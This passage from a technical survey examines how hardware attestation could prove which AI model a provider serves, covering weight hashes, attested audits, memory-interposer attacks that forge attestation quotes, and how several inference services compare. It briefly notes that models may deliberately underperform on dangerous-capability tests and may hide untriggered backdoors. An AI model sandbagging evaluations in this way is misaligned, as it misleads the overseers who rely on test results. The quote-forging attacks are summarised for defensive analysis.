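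With this formula, a program can produce any set of probabilities, as long as the original model gives each chosen token some chance of appearing. A different model with no adjustment could produce the same probabilities. Camargo concludes that an auditor who sees only the answers can't tell whether a bias comes from the weights or from the software around them. The argument is mathematical, and Camargo doesn't claim that any major provider secretly adjusts its answers like this. The provider still has to run the full model, so the method saves no money, and the motive would be influence or advertising.

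Camargo proposes a signed record with separate hashes for the weights, the adjustment rules, the sampling settings and the serving code. This would fill several gaps in Sharif's record, but a hash of the adjustment rules has the same timing problem as a hash of the weights. If the program reads the rules from an ordinary file after launch, the provider can change them without affecting the launch measurement. The simplest fix is to put the rules on the same verified disk as the model, so one root hash covers both.

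That works only for settings that stay fixed while the deployment runs. The system prompt and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, can differ between requests, so they belong in the payload that the program signs with each answer.

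## What a hash tells someone who cannot see the weights

Anyone can recompute the hash of an open model, but if Heron is closed, the customer has no weights to hash. The developer supplies 9c41… as the reference value and the deployment attests the same value, but the match shows only that the server loaded the file the developer chose. In Imamura's words, the customer learns that "something with this digest is running inside the TEE".

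A customer who suspects that a closed model is an open one under a new name could hash the open model's files and compare the result with the attested hash. A match would confirm the suspicion, but a mismatch would prove little, because the developer could have changed the hash by altering a single byte.

### An objection from 2004

Imamura traces the problem to Sadeghi and Stüble's *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (2004). They argued that someone who asks for an attestation wants to know how a platform behaves rather than exactly which software it runs.

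Their complaint was about ordinary computers with a TPM. An outsider could find out what software a digest stood for, but there were too many digests to judge. A company that wanted to approve only trustworthy machines would have to examine every operating system at every patch level, so in practice it would approve a few common ones and shut out alternatives such as Linux. The digests also changed with every update, and attackers could use them to learn what a machine was running. With a closed model, the customer may have only one digest to consider but can't examine what it stands for. The argument still applies, because in both cases a digest identifies something without describing it.

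Sadeghi and Stüble's remedy was a property certificate. A trusted third party examines a configuration and signs a statement that it has a certain property:

```
certificate = Sign(third party's key, configuration, property)
```

For Heron, the configuration would be the weight hash, and the property might be that the model resists at least 90 percent of the attacks in a given test. A customer who asks for a property can accept a new version once it has a certificate, whereas a list of approved hashes goes out of date with each update. *A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation* (Chen, Landfermann and colleagues, 2006) turned this idea into a concrete protocol. But as Imamura points out, such a certificate proves only that the third party signed it, not that anyone inspected the model. The developer would also have to let the third party examine its weights.

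### What an unchanged hash is good for

Tinfoil tells companies with private models that their users can verify they are getting the same model every time. This assurance is modest but useful. The hash doesn't show how well Heron handles a customer's leases, but the customer can test that in May and note the hash. If the deployment still attests 9c41… in August, the May results still apply to the weights.

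An unchanged hash doesn't rule out that the provider has served an 8-bit copy from the first day, because that copy's hash would stay the same too. If the hash changes, the customer can't tell whether the developer corrected a line in a configuration file or replaced the whole model, because the hashes of two almost identical files look as different as those of two unrelated files.

The provider could also give different customers different models. One customer would always see the hash 9c41… and another would always see 2f6a…, both under the name heron-70b-2026-04.

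### What a public log adds

The developer can also publish the weight hash in an append-only log. Everyone then sees the same entry, and the developer can't quietly remove it later. If the log had one entry for heron-70b-2026-04, the customer who saw 2f6a… would notice that it didn't match. In a dispute years later, a court that obtained the weights could hash them and compare the result with the entry.

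Willison (2024) quotes Apple's plans for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some of its devices' AI requests. Apple promised to publish the software image of every production build and list it in an append-only log. Its devices would send data only to servers that could attest to running publicly listed software, so customers wouldn't have to compare digests themselves. Researchers could also examine the published images, but they couldn't examine secret weights listed in such a log.

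The loss of outside scrutiny is serious, because such scrutiny is the main benefit that *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) expects from publication. The paper argues that attestation alone gives users too little evidence unless they build the entire software stack themselves and can review the hardware. Publishing code lets outsiders find faults sooner, though it doesn't make the code secure.

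A log can hold more than hashes. *Why Should I Trust Your Code?* (Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, 2023) proposes a public ledger, which according to Imamura can record signed claims about source code, builds and reviews. The developer could add a claim that the model with hash 9c41… resisted 93 percent of attacks. The ledger would preserve the claim, but customers would still have to trust the signer that it was true.

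### Testing secret weights inside a TEE

An attested evaluation replaces the signer's word with a test that outsiders can inspect. The general idea comes from Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing Proofs*. Two parties agree on a program that checks whether some property holds. The program runs in a TEE, takes a public input and a secret one (the "witness"), and requests a signed attestation only if the check succeeds. For a benchmark, the property could be written like this:

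```
public input x:    weight hash h, test T, score s
secret input w:    weights W
property φ(x, w):  H(W) = h  and  Run(T, W) = s
```

The customer checks that the attestation comes from genuine hardware, that the measured program correctly implements φ, and that the attestation covers the right public input. If all three checks pass, the customer knows, without seeing the weights, that weights with hash h scored s on test T.

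A zero-knowledge proof can establish the same fact mathematically, without special hardware. But according to Russinovich and colleagues, producing one takes several orders of magnitude more computation than the work being proved, while recent TEEs add less than 10 percent. Checking the hardware's signature is also fast. A laptop verified a compressed AMD SEV-SNP report of about 640 bytes in 13 milliseconds.

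In exchange, the customer has to trust the chip. If an undetected hardware fault changed a result, the TEE could sign the wrong score, whereas a zero-knowledge proof with the same fault would fail verification. Russinovich and colleagues acknowledge that "evidence" may be more accurate than "proof".

Imamura's Attestable Audit, which he presented in autumn 2026, applies this method to a developer whom the customer doesn't trust. An open auditor program examines the secret artifact inside a TEE and puts a hash of its findings in the report data. For model weights, the certificate amounts to this:

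```
certificate = Quote(report data = H(weight hash, test settings, verdict))
```

The program works out the verdict itself, so the developer has no chance to enter one. The full design also covers secret source code, which a second program compiles inside a TEE and ties to the finished software. Weights don't need compiling, so Imamura leaves out that step.

### From a benchmark score to a served model

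One of Imamura's examples is a benchmark for prompt injection, in which text in a document contains instructions meant to take over the model. For a closed Heron, the chain would work as follows (the numbers are invented):

1. The auditor program's authors publish its source code. The customer rebuilds the program and calculates its measurement, b2d7….
2. On 20 April, the developer starts the auditor program in a confidential VM with GPUs and loads Heron's weights.
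3. The program hashes the weights and gets 9c41….
4. The program runs 1,000 attacks, and the model resists 930.
5. The program hashes the weight hash, the test settings and the score together and obtains a quote with the result in the report data. The quote and these three values form the certificate.
6. On 4 May, heron-eu-07 starts. Its open inference program hashes the weights it loads, gets 9c41… and includes this value in its own evidence.
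7. The customer checks the certificate's signature, finds the measurement b2d7… and recomputes the report data.
8. The customer checks the deployment's evidence and finds 9c41… there too.

The customer now knows that heron-eu-07 loaded the weights that resisted 930 attacks in April. If the developer had changed the score, step 7 would fail. If it had tested the large model and then served a small one, the hashes in step 8 would differ. Both programs must hash the files in the same way, or the hashes would differ even when the weights are the same.

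The certificate records a finished test, so it doesn't need a nonce from the customer. It can cover any number of deployments, even on another company's chips. If the chip maker revokes the firmware version used for the audit, the developer has to run the test again.

### What researchers have built

Imamura's prototype implements only certificate creation, and its input is a Python script, which is much simpler than a model. The prototype runs on Intel SGX. It checks the script's syntax, scans it with the security analyser Bandit, and obtains a quote that covers the script's digest and the results of the checks. Imamura reports no timings.

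The version for model weights on a confidential GPU has been described but not implemented. It would also have the problem of joining CPU and GPU evidence, because the auditor program has to send its benchmark to a GPU, just as the inference program sends its work to one.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tested a real language model in *Attestable Audits*. In their design, the developer and the auditor each send encrypted material to a trusted execution environment (TEE), so the developer doesn't see the test questions and the auditor doesn't see the weights. The TEE releases a single overall result and records a certificate in a public log.

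When the developer later serves the model, another TEE downloads the certificate, hashes the model and shuts down if the hash is wrong. Each answer then comes with an attestation that covers the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

The team ran Llama-3.1-8B on the CPU in Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE. They reduced the model's weights to 4 bits each so that it would fit in memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summaries and toxic language.

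| | Enclave, 4-bit | Ordinary CPU, 4-bit | GPU, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| General knowledge accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

By these figures, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, which matches the figure for an ordinary CPU compared with the GPU. Speed is a bigger obstacle than price. At 1.84 tokens per second, auditing a million tokens would cost only $58 but take more than six days.

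Most of the delay came from using a CPU, since the enclave reduced the speed by only about 10 percent. Confidential GPUs should therefore make such audits much faster. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that confidential GPU inference has an overhead of under 7 percent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and near zero for a 70-billion-parameter one. Schnabl and colleagues also considered the lack of multi-GPU support a limit, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* has since tested a confidential server with eight GPUs. The *PAL*M* prototype, which can also attest evaluations, already runs on an H100.

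*Attestable Audits* describes the result as bound to the model and the test, but its pseudocode attests only the hashes of the model and the test and publishes the result separately. If an implementer followed the pseudocode literally, someone could put a different score next to a genuine signature. An easy fix would be to include the result in the certificate, as Imamura's certificate includes the verdict.

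The design also lets a developer audit a quantized copy and serve the full model, with another certificate showing that the copy came from the original. This approach calls for caution because, in the table, the 4-bit model's accuracy was 7.5 percentage points lower than the 16-bit model's, though differences in context size may explain part of the gap.

### What a certified score can miss

The developer chooses which certificates to show. Imamura warns that a verdict means only that one audit with certain settings produced a certain result, and that other audits may have failed. He recommends that customers specify the audits they require.

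Even then, the developer could repeat the required audit and show only the best result. Schnabl and colleagues ran the same 4-bit model on three CPU set-ups, and its accuracy ranged from 48.6 to 52.6 percent. They attribute the differences to random sampling.

A developer could also train the model on a published test. Schnabl and colleagues prevent this by keeping the questions secret, but the customer then receives the hash of a test they can't read. As with hashes of secret weights, they have to trust others about what was hashed, in this case the auditor and the regulator who approved the test.

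A benchmark can also miss the property that matters. Heron might resist 930 attacks and still summarise leases badly, or contain a backdoor that none of the 1,000 prompts triggers. Some models can deliberately underperform on tests for dangerous abilities, and a TEE would still certify the low score. The score also depends on the auditor's settings, so a different system prompt in deployment could make the model easier to attack.

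A benchmark score may not be precise enough for a customer who mainly suspects a substitution. In a separate test outside the enclave, Schnabl and colleagues found that the 4-bit model answered 56.2 percent of the knowledge questions correctly and the 8-bit model 57.5 percent, counting only valid responses. A developer could audit a quantized copy honestly, serve it under the full model's name and show a certificate with nearly the same score.

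A more direct audit would read the weight files and report the number of parameters and their numerical precision. Imamura doesn't discuss this use, but his design allows it because it can certify anything a program can compute. The customer would still need the deployment's measured start-up settings to rule out that the weights were converted to 8 bits during loading. A developer might also pad a small model with useless parameters, so the audit should include a benchmark.

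All of this depends on the auditor program. If one of its tools is malicious, the chip will still sign the verdict, which is why Imamura requires the program to be open to inspection. Russinovich and colleagues make the same point about proofs in general, since customers can't review the run and so have to review the code. With a large model, that code includes an inference engine and NVIDIA's CUDA software, which is partly closed.

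Imamura also recommends that a neutral party, such as a cloud company, host the auditor program. A developer with physical access to the machine might be able to extract its attestation key and forge a certificate for a test that never took place. Every deployment with the same weight hash would then appear to have passed.

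## What attack experiments did to the hardware evidence

A provider that owns its servers can open them and attach equipment to the memory. In autumn 2025, researchers published three such attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Two of the attacks produced false attestation quotes that passed verification.

All three attacks used an interposer, a small device that sits between the processor and a memory module. The processor encrypts everything it writes to memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, which an attacker can exploit without breaking the cipher. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, traces the weakness to the move of TEEs from PCs to servers. Intel's PC chips used stronger encryption but could protect only 512 MB of memory, while the server design protects up to 1 TB.

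### Three attacks on server memory

| Attack | Platforms | Reported cost and time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Under 50 euros | Read and write access to SGX's protected memory, which puts attestation keys within reach |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 and 45 minutes | A signing key, and forged SGX quotes that Intel's verification library accepted |
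| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000, and 3 or 15 minutes | On Intel, a key that can certify false attestation keys, and forged quotes that passed; on AMD, signing keys from inside a confidential VM |

The price of Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, where some of the attack's researchers work. The WireTap figures come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs. The survey gives the duration of TEE.fail as about 15 minutes, while Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a report that gives it as three minutes.

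TEE.fail matters most for a deployment like Heron's because it works against TDX, which protects whole virtual machines, and against recent servers. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and the Xeon 6 as affected.

The stolen Intel key belongs to one machine, and Intel issues a certificate for it. The machine normally uses this key to certify the attestation key that signs its quotes. Chuang and colleagues used it to certify their own attestation keys, and could then sign any quote on any computer. According to the Ritual survey, one of their forged TDX quotes contained nonsensical measurements and still received "UpToDate", Intel's highest trust level.

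The AMD result is narrower. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, running inside a confidential VM, but not the chip's attestation key. *TEE Anchor* explains that SGX and TDX keep their attestation keys in main memory, where an interposer can reach them. An inference signing key on an AMD server is still at risk because it is an ordinary secret inside the VM. An attacker who recovered it could sign answers outside the VM, and the quote covering the key would still be genuine.

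The attacker needs physical access to the server and, for TEE.fail, control of its operating system. These are serious obstacles for a stranger but not for a provider that owns the server. The provider needs to succeed only once, on any spare machine of the right kind, because forged quotes work anywhere.

The researchers attacked test versions of several blockchain services. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack, but this is only mildly reassuring because a successful forgery looks like a valid quote.

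### The borrowed GPU report

Chuang and colleagues also tested dstack, Phala Network's software kit for running packaged programs in TDX. They combined their forged TDX evidence with an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

The GPU evidence was genuine but came from a GPU that was not running the workload, so the researchers did not have to break into a GPU or steal a key from NVIDIA.

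A remote customer relies on the quote to show that the VM's software accepts reports only from the GPUs it uses. A provider with one stolen CPU key can run other software and forge a quote that lists the measurements of the approved driver and program. This removes the customer's check and can make the evidence from both chips useless for identifying a model, even if all of NVIDIA's keys are safe.

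The provider would still need access to a genuine GPU, perhaps a rented one, whenever a customer sent a new nonce.

### What remains of each field

Suppose Heron's provider has extracted a key from a spare Intel server and serves the 8-bit copy on ordinary GPUs, but publishes the usual deployment attestation with the full-precision model's weight hash, 9c41…. The table goes through the record, assuming the customer performs every check in the earlier worked example.

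| Part of the record | What the provider can do | What the customer still learns |
|---|---|---|
| Quote | Invent the measurements, the runtime registers and the report data | Someone has a key that Intel certified for a real machine |
| GPU reports | Obtain them from GPUs elsewhere | Genuine GPUs answered the nonce |
| Inference public key | Create the key pair on any computer and copy it | Someone with the private key signed the answer |
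| Weight hash | Enter the hash of a model that isn't running | The provider claims to run that model |
| Digest of the weight record | Link to an audit certificate that is also forged | The linked record has not changed |
| Names, key-list address and timestamp | Write what it likes, as before | The provider's account of the deployment |
| Provider's signature | Sign the false record with its real key | The provider issued the record |

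The customer's software would recompute the hash D from the key, the weight hash, the GPU reports and the nonce, and would find the same value in the report data. The formula is sound, but it relies on the quote coming from a real confidential VM.

What survives is the provider's signed statement, which is worth as much as it would be with no hardware evidence at all.

Saved evidence becomes less useful too. An auditor in 2027 might receive a quote that the provider says it obtained in May 2026. If the machine's key has leaked since then, the auditor can't tell from the quote alone whether it is genuine or a recent forgery. An entry in a public log from May 2026 would rule out a later forgery, but not one that the provider made at the time.

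### Secrecy and model identity

An attack can expose a customer's data without changing which model answers. For example, a technician at the company that houses Heron's servers could use an interposer to read a customer's lease. The lease would no longer be confidential, but the full model would still have written the summary, and every entry in the record would be true.

In the forged deployment, by contrast, the customer gets the wrong model, and no protected machine has to be running Heron. The provider can also read the lease, because it arrives on an ordinary server, but even a customer who doesn't need privacy would be deceived about the model.

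If the technician reads the inference signing key instead of the lease, the loss of secrecy leads to a loss of identity, because the technician can use the key to sign another model's answers.

The Ritual survey points out that when several operators run the same workload, one honest operator can expose a false result, but each operator that holds a secret is another place where it can leak. Customers of an open model could check for false results by comparing answers from several hosts, as long as the hosts used settings that made their answers reproducible. If Heron is closed, it may have only one host, and its customers couldn't make this comparison.

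### What the chip makers offer

Intel and AMD consider these attacks outside the scope of their products' protections. Intel refers to its 2021 paper on the limits of its server memory encryption and did not plan to issue a public vulnerability entry for WireTap or Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail. NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks, according to Wombatech (2025).

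This position is consistent, and it suits a company that rents a server from a cloud provider it trusts to keep the hardware physically secure, but not an API customer who suspects the provider. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain services, many of which use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator.

Updates can't repair the memory encryption. SecurityWeek (2025) reports that the Battering RAM researchers confirmed this for their attack, and Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the encryption engine through microcode, the low-level instructions it can update after sale. Intel recommends an integrity mode on some newer Xeons as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirects memory addresses. This mode checks for altered data, so it would not be enough to stop WireTap and TEE.fail, which only had to read memory.

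Updates help against software attacks. AMD has responded to several attacks on SEV-SNP with updates that raise the version number in its attestation reports. A customer can then reject older versions, provided that the chip reports its version correctly.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, broke that condition on EPYC Milan, AMD's first server processors with SEV-SNP. On these chips, the attestation key depends on both a root secret and the firmware version. In simplified form, the chip derives each version's secret like this:

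```
secret for version v = H applied (255 − v) times to the root secret
```

Newer firmware has a higher version number, so deriving its secret from the root secret takes fewer hashes. Nobody can reverse the hash, so old firmware can't work out a newer version's secret. But anyone who has the root secret can calculate the secret for every version.

Shen and Qin extracted the root secret using software alone. They first used a flaw described in a 2021 AMD bulletin to run their own code on the chip's security processor, then exploited weak protection of the secret's storage on the chip. The attacker needs full control of the host and its firmware, but can get it through the server's remote management system without opening the case. With the root secret, the attacker can forge a valid report for any firmware version.

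AMD replied in April 2026 that it saw no need for action, because the attack starts with a flaw it had already disclosed. The attack does start there, but AMD's 2021 fix relied on customers spotting old firmware in the report, and a forged report can show the newest version. The safest response for a customer is to reject evidence from Milan processors. The experiment does not show whether later generations have the same weakness.

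A genuine quote can also mislead. The Ritual survey describes BadAML, an attack in which the host supplies configuration tables containing code that the VM's kernel then runs. On SEV-SNP, the start-up measurement doesn't cover these tables, so the quote can show the expected software even after the host has altered it. TDX can measure the tables if the operator configures it correctly. Better measurement solves this problem without requiring the customer to trust anyone new.

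Intel or AMD could revoke the certificate of a machine whose key had leaked, but only if someone reported the leak, and a provider that attacked its own server would have no reason to do so. *TEE Anchor* warns that even when an honest owner reports a leak, the chip maker's revocation may not take effect immediately.

### Proving whose machine it is

A forged Intel quote still contains the identity of the machine that the key came from, because Intel's certificate includes it. A customer could therefore accept only machines that a trusted organisation has identified as its own, which would exclude the provider's spare server.

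| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Processors | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's cloud key (VLEK) | AMD and a registered cloud company | AMD | Part of AMD's specification |
| Platform Ownership Endorsement | The machine's owner | Intel | Intel's software and a draft format |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that manages the machine | Intel, AMD and Arm | Prototype |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company, through a TPM | Intel TDX | Prototype on Google Cloud |
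| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organisations | Machines that they have inspected | Early registry |

*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines Intel's version as a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. According to the Ritual survey, the tools had not yet been released, but *TEE Anchor* reported in September 2026 that Intel was shipping them with its attestation software.

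*TEE Anchor* applies the same idea to processors from several makers. An organisation signs a certificate for each processor's unique identifier, and the customer compares that identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. The organisation can withdraw a certificate itself when it sells a machine or discovers an attack. In tests, the extra check took about five milliseconds, though the Arm tests used an emulator because no production hardware was available.

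*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes the scheme in the fourth row. The cloud company certifies a TPM, and the customer checks that the TPM and the confidential VM recorded matching start-up measurements. This check is meant to prevent a provider from combining a quote from one machine with proof of location from another. SEV-SNP lacks the runtime registers the method needs. The researchers trust the cloud company because it would lose more in reputation and revenue by physically attacking its own customers than it could gain.

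In a separate project, members of the Proof of Cloud Alliance verify where machines are and vote on additions to a shared registry, so the customer doesn't depend on a single owner. According to the Ritual survey, human inspection was the only method in use, and the public couldn't yet search the registry.

With all these schemes, the customer has to trust whoever guards the machine. This is an improvement if Heron's provider rents its servers from an independent cloud company, because the provider can't attach an interposer in that company's building and the customer can reject a quote from a machine outside it. The customer still has to trust the chip maker and the measured software.

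If the provider owns the data centre, its signature on a list of machines adds almost no protection against model substitution, because the provider could open the machines it vouches for. *TEE Anchor* explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines. To guard against substitution, a customer would need outside inspectors, and would have to trust that nobody opened a server after the inspectors left.

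A guarded building also doesn't prevent the Milan attack, which an administrator can carry out remotely. Someone who extracted the secret from a listed Milan chip could impersonate it from anywhere until the organisation withdrew the chip's certificate. The building doesn't protect secrecy against legal demands either. According to the Ritual survey, the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which are demands for records that come with a gag order. This threat mainly concerns secrecy, because a government that wants to read prompts has no obvious reason to swap the model.

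When the survey appeared, cloud companies differed in what they signed. Google Cloud's ordinary TDX quotes contained no signature from Google about the machine's location, so someone running Google's published firmware in a basement could get a quote that looked the same. Microsoft Azure supplied a signed link to its cloud, but the quote measured a layer of Microsoft software instead of the customer's operating system. That layer managed the virtual TPM that provided the operating system's measurements. Azure customers therefore got better evidence of location but had to trust Microsoft for more of the software evidence.

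### Closer links between CPU and GPU

TDX Connect is Intel's version of Trusted I/O, the planned direct link between a GPU and a confidential VM's memory. On an uncompromised machine, it would let the platform enforce the pairing, and the customer would rely less on the driver and more on the CPU and GPU makers' firmware.

A GPU report that identified the software at the other end of the GPU's connection would not stop the attack that Chuang and colleagues demonstrated. A provider with a stolen Intel key could still forge a quote attesting to that software and to a protected connection with an approved GPU.

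Closer coupling would therefore work best with a list of known machines. The schemes in the table identify CPUs, but each GPU report also contains a unique identifier. An independent data centre could sign a list of which GPUs belong to which CPU. The customer would then notice if Heron's quote came from one server and its GPU reports from another, but would have to trust the data centre to keep the list accurate when it replaced a GPU.

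## What running services attest and what outside tests find

Companies that sell AI inference with hardware evidence mostly advertise privacy, so they attest the key that encrypts the customer's prompt. Some also attest a key that signs answers. Of the six services compared here, only Tinfoil documents a hash of the model's weights in the attested configuration.

### Six services compared

Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* describes how the company serves models from confidential VMs. Cohere, which develops its own language models, explains in *Remote Attestation* how customers can check its Model Vault Encrypted service. Chutes runs models on independent operators' machines, and Agar's *I built an open-source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute* describes the system he built there.

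Phala's gateway is a server in a confidential VM that forwards requests to models elsewhere. It returns signed receipts, which Phala describes in *Verify a Response*. NEAR AI Cloud signs each chat answer, according to a copy of its instructions in skills.cat's *NEAR AI Cloud*. Details of Apple's Private Cloud Compute come from *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026), and the rest of the table relies on what the companies publish about themselves.

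| Service | Which key is attested? | Is a weight hash in the attested configuration? | Who checks the GPU report? | Does the client check automatically? | Can an outsider recompute the expected values? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tinfoil | Two encryption keys, for connections and for message contents | Yes | The VM, as it starts | Yes, with Tinfoil's software | Yes, for open models |
| Cohere | An encryption key | None listed | NVIDIA's service | Yes, with Cohere's proxy | Yes, according to Cohere |
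| Chutes | An encryption key | None listed | Chutes, and the customer on request | No, the check is optional | Not yet |
| Phala | Keys for receipts and connections | None listed | Depends on the company that hosts the model | Only with special software | Only with an independent list of approved releases |
| NEAR AI Cloud | A key that signs answers | None listed | The customer, through NVIDIA's service | No, the customer follows a list of steps | Unclear |
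| Apple | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Partly, because Apple publishes its server images |

Tinfoil's configuration file lists the root hash of the model's disk, and the kernel's start-up command contains a hash of that file. The chip measures the command, so the chip's evidence covers the weights through two hashes. The VM also checks its GPUs and does not start if a check fails. The customer never sees the GPU reports and relies on the measured start-up code to have checked them.

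The customer's software checks a router in a separate confidential VM, and the router checks the model's VM. The router's program contains a fixed list that assigns a public code repository to each model name. Tinfoil can't change this list without changing the router's measurement.

However, the router accepts the latest release in each repository. Suppose Heron ran on Tinfoil, and the company published a release with the root hash of an 8-bit copy. The router would accept the new release, the router's measurement would stay the same, and the customer's automatic check would still pass. The switch would leave a record in a public log, and the router publishes the release it currently accepts for each model. A customer who compared these regularly could notice the change, but the standard software doesn't make this comparison.

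Tinfoil is testing a feature that lets customers require a particular release of the software they connect to, which for ordinary requests is the router. Each VM puts a hash of its attestation evidence in its connection certificate, which is recorded in public certificate logs. This leaves a lasting record of every VM start, though Tinfoil offers no supported tool for reconstructing the evidence from the logs.

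Chutes publishes its reference values, the measurements it accepts for each type of machine, and a customer can compare a quote with them. But outsiders could not derive those measurements from the source code, because Agar was still working on the reproducible builds this requires. Chutes itself checks each machine when it starts, when it joins the network and whenever it receives a new workload.

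A Chutes customer can also request evidence. Chutes' *End-to-End Encrypted AI Inference with Post-Quantum Cryptography* describes a quote whose report data contains a hash of the customer's nonce and the encryption key. This binds the key well, but the check is optional. According to Chutes' *Private inference*, the customer needs an account key to fetch the evidence.

### From evidence to encryption key at Cohere

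A company that uses Model Vault Encrypted runs Cohere's proxy, a program that encrypts requests before they leave the company's network. On AMD servers, a connection works like this:

1. The confidential VM starts, and the platform measures its firmware, kernel, configuration and workload. Software in the VM generates an encryption key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory.
2. The customer's proxy sends the VM a nonce and receives the public key and the raw evidence.
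3. The proxy checks the CPU's evidence against AMD's certificates. It sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's service and checks the signature on the result.
4. The proxy compares the measurements with a policy that Cohere has published. It accepts the policy only if the release has a valid signature, which is also in a public log.
5. The proxy confirms that the evidence covers its nonce and the public key.
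6. The proxy encrypts the request with that key and sends it. Cohere's load balancer, which distributes requests among machines, can forward the request but can't read it.

If any check fails, the proxy refuses to connect and sends no data.

On Intel servers, Intel's attestation service examines the evidence and issues a token that is valid for a few minutes. The customer's proxy checks the token and doesn't send a nonce to the VM. Cohere uses what Birkholz and colleagues call the background-check model on AMD and the passport model on Intel.

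Intel also offers proof that its attestation service ran unmodified code, and Cohere recommends this proof as protection against a dishonest operator of the service. The proof consists of SGX quotes, which the WireTap researchers have forged, so an operator who had extracted a key from a vulnerable server could forge it too.

According to Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment*, the evidence on AMD includes a launch measurement that covers the Microsoft firmware that runs a virtual TPM. The virtual TPM's registers then cover the kernel, the start-up command, the system disk and the policy that limits which containers may run.

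Cohere's two documents describe the report data differently. According to one, this field contains the encryption key, while the other says that on AMD it covers the virtual TPM's keys. Both could be correct if the virtual TPM signs the encryption key, but neither document explains that step.

Neither document lists a hash of the weights. The evidence would still cover the weights indirectly if they are on the measured system disk or inside an approved container. Without that information, a customer can confirm that Cohere's approved software will receive the prompt, but not which model version will answer it.

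Cohere also attaches an attestation certificate to every response. The company describes it as proof of the policy, CPU, GPU and software, but does not mention a signature over the answer. Cohere warns that the green shield in its app is even weaker evidence, because nothing connects the display to the customer's request.

### Services that sign their answers

Sharif wrote in March 2026 that no production system signs outputs in a way that binds them to "specific model versions and training data". This does not rule out systems that sign individual outputs without this binding.

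Several services sign their outputs. Phala's earlier guide, *Confidential AI API*, describes a signing key that the service generates in a TEE and uses to sign every result. OpenGradient's *Verify Attestation* describes signatures made inside a TEE with a key listed in a public blockchain registry. NEAR AI Cloud puts the address of its signing key in the quote's report data, and customers can fetch a signature for each chat.

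These descriptions contradict the broader claim, at least today, but not Sharif's full statement, because none of them mentions training data. The guides are undated, so they don't establish which services were already signing answers in March.

The signatures also differ in what they cover. EigenCloud's *Verify Signature*, in a preview copy of the company's documentation, gives this rule for the signed message:

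```
message = chain ID + model name + prompt + output
```

The model name is the provider's label, not a weight hash. The rule also puts no separators between the four parts, which creates the ambiguity that the "encode" function in the binding formula prevents. In EigenCloud's example, the prompt is "HelloWorld" and the output is "AI response here". The same signature would fit the prompt "Hello" and the output "WorldAI response here". In a dispute, someone could move words from the prompt to the output without invalidating the signature.

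Phala's newer receipts avoid this problem by hashing the request and the response separately. The attested gateway signs both hashes along with a record of which model host it checked. But the gateway does not run the model. According to Phala, the receipt alone is only the gateway's assertion about the host, so the customer also has to examine the host's evidence.

NanoGPT, which resells access to several of these services, has tested how much evidence a customer can actually get. NanoGPT's *TEE Verification* covers models served through RedPill, a gateway whose receipts have the same structure as Phala's. The tests found large differences between model hosts:

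| Model host behind RedPill | What RedPill's record contains |
|---|---|
| Tinfoil | No hardware evidence, and an unknown GPU status |
| NEAR AI | Evidence for NEAR AI's gateway but not for the machine that runs the model |
| Chutes | Evidence for one machine, with an encryption key taken from Chutes' list of machines and not from the quote |

These gaps are in RedPill's records, and the hosts may have evidence of their own. A customer who connects to Tinfoil directly can check much more. But someone who buys through two intermediaries may receive a valid signature but no evidence about the machine that ran the model.

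RedPill's older reports have a similar problem with GPUs. The quote doesn't cover the GPU evidence, and the report doesn't identify whose GPUs produced it. NanoGPT tells customers not to treat it as evidence for the host that answered.

In NanoGPT's tests, RedPill had deleted receipts within a day, so an auditor investigating an answer months later would need a copy that the customer had saved. NanoGPT normally rewrites complete responses before passing them on, which changes their hashes, so customers who want to check the signature have to request the original bytes.

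The need to verify measurements can also limit availability. As of 19 November 2026, NanoGPT had suspended eight model listings because the measurements of their TEEs were awaiting independent verification. Withholding a service seems better than selling it with unchecked measurements, but the suspension shows that reference values need continuing work.

### Anthropic's design and the largest providers

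The design paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic shows how a developer could serve a closed model from a TEE without revealing its weights. Its main principles are:

- The program in the TEE should be a generic loader that can run many models and contains no secrets.
- The weights should stay encrypted outside the TEE. A key management service releases the decryption key only after checking the TEE's attestation.
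- The parties whose data or weights the program handles should be able to inspect its source code.
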